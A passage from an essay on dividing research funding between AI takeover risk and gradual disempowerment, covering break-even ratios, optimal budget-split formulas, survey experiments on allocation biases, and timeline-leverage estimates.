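In the first view, the risk estimates hardly matter. Doubling the fast risk to 10 per cent would raise the ratio only from 1.0 to 1.06, so the choice depends almost entirely on how much effort it takes to cut each risk by a percentage point and how much survivors of the fast threat would do about the slow one themselves.

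Critch's figures favour work on the slow threat, but a low counterfactual share and easier progress against the fast threat can together cancel that advantage, even if neither would alone. If survivors would do 40 per cent of the work on the slow threat anyway, and the same effort gained 1.7 times as many points against the fast threat as against the slow one, the two kinds of work would be about equally good. Poor prospects in the rescued worlds would favour work on the slow threat. If those worlds were only half as likely as other surviving worlds to get past the slow threat, every ratio in the table would halve.

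If the fast risk is 90 per cent, slow-threat work must add at least five times as many percentage points of survival as fast-threat work to do as much good. But the same danger makes points of fast survival hard to gain. Cutting the fast threat's cumulative hazard by 0.01 raises a 10 per cent chance of survival by only 0.1 points, while the same cut to the slow threat's hazard raises a 50 per cent chance by 0.5 points. The two kinds of work are therefore equally valuable if a unit of hazard costs the same to remove from either threat. Someone this pessimistic about the fast threat has a strong reason to favour work on it only if a million dollars removes more hazard from it than from the slow threat.

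Many people will be unsure which row to believe. Someone who gives each view a one-in-three chance should value a point of fast survival at 0.56 and a point of slow survival at 0.57 before applying the counterfactual share. These values are nearly equal, so the probabilities give someone this unsure little reason to favour either threat, and they should look harder at costs.

### The best split of a fixed budget

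The rule applies only to the next unit of work. Larger amounts of work change the survival chances along the way, which changes how much another percentage point is worth.

Suppose the budget is T, and v of it goes to the fast threat. Let a1 and a2 be the two threats' addressability, the gain in survival chance per dollar. The chance of surviving both is then

(S1 + a1 × v) × (S2 + a2 × (T − v))

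Moving a dollar from the slow threat to the fast one adds a1 times the second bracket and subtracts a2 times the first. At the best split, these cancel out. Dividing both by a1 × a2 gives

S1/a1 + v = S2/a2 + (T − v)

Elga and colleagues, who prove the general result for any number of independent risks, call the ratio S/a a risk's complacency. It is the amount of money needed to raise the chance of survival from zero to its present level if every dollar added as much as a dollar does now. The best plan is to spend on the threat with the lower complacency until the money spent there equals the difference between the two complacencies, then divide the rest equally between the threats.

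If $100 million raises the chance of surviving either threat by one percentage point, Critch's figures give complacencies of $6.5 billion for the fast threat and $2.3 billion for the slow one. The first $4.2 billion should then go to the slow threat. With $6 billion to spend, the best split is $5.1 billion for the slow threat and $0.9 billion for the fast one, which gives a 55 per cent chance of surviving both, compared with 50 per cent for an even split. But if $100 million raised the chance of surviving the fast threat by three points, that threat's complacency would fall to $2.2 billion. The first $140 million or so should then go to the fast threat, and the rest should be split evenly.

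These calculations assume that the hundredth million spent achieves as much as the first, which Elga and colleagues admit is unrealistic. If doubling the spending on a threat instead halves its cumulative hazard, the total hazard is lowest when spending on each threat is proportional to the square root of the product of its current hazard and current spending.

Suppose also that the fast threat now gets ten dollars for every dollar spent on the slow one, which gives the slow one 9 per cent of the total. Its best share would be 24 per cent on the first view, 37 per cent on the second and 15 per cent on the third. Even someone who thinks a takeover is 90 per cent likely should want more spending on the slow threat than there is now, because each of the first few people working on a problem achieves much more than the thousandth.

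This conclusion holds only if the two hazards respond equally well to money. At the current split, the next dollar would remove 10 times as much hazard from the slow threat as from the fast one in the first view, 34 times as much in the second and 3 times as much in the third. Those margins shrink if the counterfactual share is low or if, as Duvenaud worries, progress on the slow threat is much harder to make. If only a fifth of early work on the slow threat counted, the next dollar would still do more good there in the first two views but not in the third. If slow-threat work were also ten times as hard, the next dollar would do more good on the fast threat in all three.

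### How people divide the money

Elga and colleagues tested whether people find the best split unaided. They asked Americans recruited online to imagine running an organisation that reduces existential risk, with $100 million to divide among three independent disasters. Participants learned how likely each disaster was and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that probability. The participants' aim was to minimise the chance that any disaster happened. Each person saw six of 120 problems. Across three versions of the task, 2,072 people passed the attention check.

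On average, people divided the money too evenly. The researchers measured evenness by entropy, which is 0 when one disaster gets everything and about 1.1 when all three get the same. The best allocations averaged 0.83, roughly the entropy of a split of 64, 29 and 7 per cent. Participants in the first version averaged 1.03, roughly that of a split of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Averaging could explain some of the gap, since a group's average split can look even when each member favours a different disaster.

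Participants gave more to disasters that money could do more about, as they should, but they responded too weakly to the chance of survival. The researchers fitted a simple formula with one weight for each factor. Matching the best allocations required weights of 2.98 on addressability and 3.63 on the chance of survival, while participants' choices implied weights of 2.39 and 0.97. Participants therefore missed much of what makes this kind of problem unusual, which is that raising a 4 per cent chance of survival to 9 per cent can be worth more than raising a 40 per cent chance to 80 per cent.

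Describing the benefits differently didn't help. One version expressed them as increases in the chance of avoiding each disaster. Another also gave the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance, which is nearly the whole answer. Allocations stayed much the same in both, and the implied weight on survival chances fell, to 0.34 and 0.40. The multiplying factors also seem to have confused people, because 59 per cent of those who saw them failed the attention check, against about a third in the other versions.

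*The Worst-First Heuristic* (Lewis, Feiler and Adner, 2022) reports what looks like the opposite mistake. In its nine experiments, with 3,653 participants, success required two independent events, and participants chose which one to make more likely. If the events have chances of 20 and 40 per cent, raising the 20 to 35 or the 40 to 70 gives the same 14 per cent chance of success. Participants preferred to improve the weaker chance, even when the alternative was to raise the 40 to 74, which would have been slightly better.

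Differences between the tasks could explain this. When people can improve only one of two requirements, the weaker one stands out as the problem to fix, but when they can divide a budget among three disasters, giving something to each is an easy compromise. A grant-maker could make either mistake, depending on how staff present the options.

Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete allocations, each labelled with how much it would reduce the overall risk, instead of asking them to compare projects by risk reduction per dollar. They did not test this, but Lewis and colleagues provide some support for it. In their work, the bias towards the weaker link did not appear when participants chose between two complete lotteries, though it persisted when participants saw the overall effect of a single improvement with no alternative to compare. A foundation's board would probably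 do better to compare two or three whole budgets than to approve grants one at a time. Neither group studied experienced grant-makers, although Lewis and colleagues found the bias in a sample of managers.

In an online discussion of the experiment, a reader named Vasco objected that none of this matters much in practice. In one of the paper's problems, the disasters had probabilities of 98, 91 and 57 per cent, leaving humanity less than one chance in a thousand of surviving them all. Vasco thinks every real risk of near-term extinction is very small. When all the risks are 10 per cent or less, the gain in overall survival is nearly the sum of the reductions in each risk, so a funder can buy whichever reduction is cheapest. Elga largely agreed. If humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving one risk and a 99 per cent chance of surviving another, adding a percentage point to the first chance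 is worth 10 per cent more than adding one to the second. If the lower chance is 80 per cent, it is worth about 24 per cent more.

The objection is right for anyone who holds the first view in the table, but Vasco's figures are for extinction. The slow threat includes futures in which everyone lives and nobody has any influence. A person can think extinction very unlikely while putting the probability of such a future well above 10 per cent.

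### When prevention is expensive

So far we have assumed that the money comes from a fixed budget that makes little difference to anyone's standard of living. Governments could face much larger bills, for example if they delayed superintelligence for a decade and also kept human staff in every essential service. Martin and Pindyck show in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that a society facing such large costs can't judge each measure separately.

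In Martin and Pindyck's simplest example, two catastrophes will strike later unless people prevent them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35 per cent of consumption, now and later. Considered alone, either measure is worth up to 40 per cent, so both seem worthwhile. Martin and Pindyck measure well-being in each period as −1 divided by consumption, which makes losses hurt more as people get poorer. Preventing neither catastrophe gives a total of −5, preventing one gives −4.62 and preventing both gives −4.73, so the best choice is to prevent exactly one. After people have paid for the first measure, the second is worth only 33 per cent to them, less than the 35 per cent it costs.

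Tackling the worst catastrophe first and then reconsidering can lead to a worse outcome than planning for all of them together. In another of their examples, preventing the largest of three catastrophes costs a third of consumption and is worth half. Preventing either of the others costs a fifth and is worth three-eighths. A society that could prevent only one should choose the largest, but one that could prevent several does best by preventing only the two smaller ones. Someone who wants to deal with takeover first and gradual disempowerment afterwards should therefore check whether the first programme would leave enough resources for the second.

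The result doesn't carry over directly to AI, because the catastrophes in this model leave people poorer but alive. A second catastrophe then makes preventing the first more valuable. In the example, people would pay 33 per cent to prevent a catastrophe if they faced no other, but 40 per cent if another was coming too, because they would be poorer and would miss the income more. In the product formula, a second threat makes preventing the first less valuable, because the second may leave nothing to enjoy. A comfortable but powerless future falls somewhere between these two cases. *Welfare costs of catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) extends the method to events that kill people by converting deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption. That makes it easier to include a pandemic, but permanent loss of control would still need its own consumption equivalent.

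A charity can ignore all this, since its grants are far too small to change national income. A government planning a long pause can't.

### Which arrival dates to plan for

The values of S1 and S2 also depend on when advanced AI arrives, so a funder has to decide which dates to prepare for. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds where AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. This is the research note, since retitled, that the formula for takeover and trajectory impact came from. Leverage means the good that a given effort would do if a particular date were right, regardless of how likely that date is.

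The note concludes that work to avert a takeover probably has the highest leverage if automation comes 2 to 10 years after January 2026, when the note appeared, and that work to improve what follows has the highest leverage if automation takes 10 years or more. One reason is that later automation leaves more time for safety research and probably means slower progress once AI research is automated, so humanity is more likely to avoid takeover and benefit from work on what follows. Another decade might also reveal much better ways to prevent gradual disempowerment, which researchers have analysed publicly in depth for only a few years. On the other hand, people who worry about AI risk have close ties to the leading companies now, and they could lose that influence if governments or Chinese developers took over the field.

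For work against takeover, the note compares how good the future would be in each case if humanity avoided takeover. Two contributors, Mia and Will, each estimated the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, empowering people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures of reflection or cooperation. Multiplying these four chances gives the estimated value of the future as a share of the best achievable one.

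| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | 2035 relative to 2027 | 2035 relative to 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 1.29 | 1.93 |
| Will | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 | 1.54 | 1.58 |

The early date loses value mainly because a few people might seize power, and the late date mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, would probably have more influence. On these figures, if the two dates are equally likely, a researcher who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in a 2035 world should prepare for 2027 instead only if the same effort would cut the risk in that world by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points. Someone who thinks 2035 is twice as likely would need a cut of more than 2.6 to 3.1 points.

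Forethought puts little weight on the numbers. Its researchers had expected later arrival to look better, because the short scenarios seem so chaotic, but the exercise left them much less sure. They say that a slightly different model, or estimates made on another day, could easily have ranked the early date first. They also assumed that the chance of reaching a near-best future after overcoming every other obstacle was the same for all dates, and set it to 1. They want readers to take away the method of multiplying progress on one problem by the chance of success on the others.

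Mia and Will's estimates differ more in their levels than in their ratios. Mia thinks a future without takeover in the 2027 case is worth 21 per cent of the best achievable one, and Will thinks it is worth 4.4 per cent. That value replaces S2* in the break-even rule, so Will should value a one-point reduction in takeover risk at about a fifth of what Mia does. This matters far more for the choice between fast and slow threats than whether the 2035 case is 29 or 54 per cent better than the 2027 case. But Will's low figure also reflects coups, selfish rulers and other ways the future could fall short, so it doesn't imply that he should move all effort to gradual disempowerment.

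### A whole field and a single funder

The case for dividing effort between the two threats comes from diminishing returns and from differences in what people are good at, and both apply mainly to the field as a whole. Economists recommend a mixed portfolio to investors partly because it reduces the variation in their returns, but a funder who wants to maximise the chance of surviving both threats gains nothing from knowing that some of the money will probably prove useful.

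Suppose the field should give 37 per cent of its money to the slow threat but gives it 9 per cent, as in the second view above. A new funder then adds a tenth of the existing total. Dividing that money according to the ideal split would raise the slow threat's share to about 12 per cent, while giving it all to the slow threat would raise the share to 17. The new funder should therefore give everything to the slow threat, even though the field as a whole should not. In general, small funders should put all their money into whichever threat is furthest below its proper share.

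This advice can go wrong if everybody follows it at once. If half the field's funders noticed the same gap and switched without telling one another, the slow threat would end up with more than half the money. Funders avoid this by publishing their plans or moving in stages. A very large foundation has to plan as if it were the whole field, because its own grants use up the best opportunities. Even a small funder may have reason to make a few grants on the other threat to learn what a point costs there, since that is the least-known number in the rule.

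Forethought also gives researchers and policymakers different advice from donors. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may do the most good by preparing for early arrival, when skilled people will be scarcer than money. Donors may do better to prepare for dates closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in two years, before new organisations exist and new staff have learned the work. A slower transition might also give donors a long period in which to hire as many AI researchers of roughly human ability as they could afford.

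Ord makes a similar distinction between individuals and the community in *Broad Timelines*. He thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for AI that transforms the world soon, while people already working on AI risk may do too little for the case where it comes late. That community should therefore pursue some projects that take five years or more, such as training students or founding a research field, which is close to the work required to address the slow threat.

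The chance of finishing too late often reduces the value of one person's project by less than it seems to. Ord once thought he had no time to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have an effect. But he gives transformative AI only a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the project keeps 80 per cent of its value. He guesses that someone whose best option takes 5 to 10 years to have an effect should stick with it about half the time, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. But he adds that safety and governance work is more neglected now than it will be later, and that in some cases this matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

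The same reasoning applies to the choice of threat. A labour economist might gain ten times as many points by working against gradual disempowerment as by working against takeover, and the reverse might be true of a specialist in detecting deception by AI models. Differences that large exceed every ratio in the first two rows of the break-even table, so on either of those views both should probably stay in their fields. In the third row, the economist's advantage is enough if survivors would do at most half of the work anyway. If they would do four-fifths of it, she should consider retraining.
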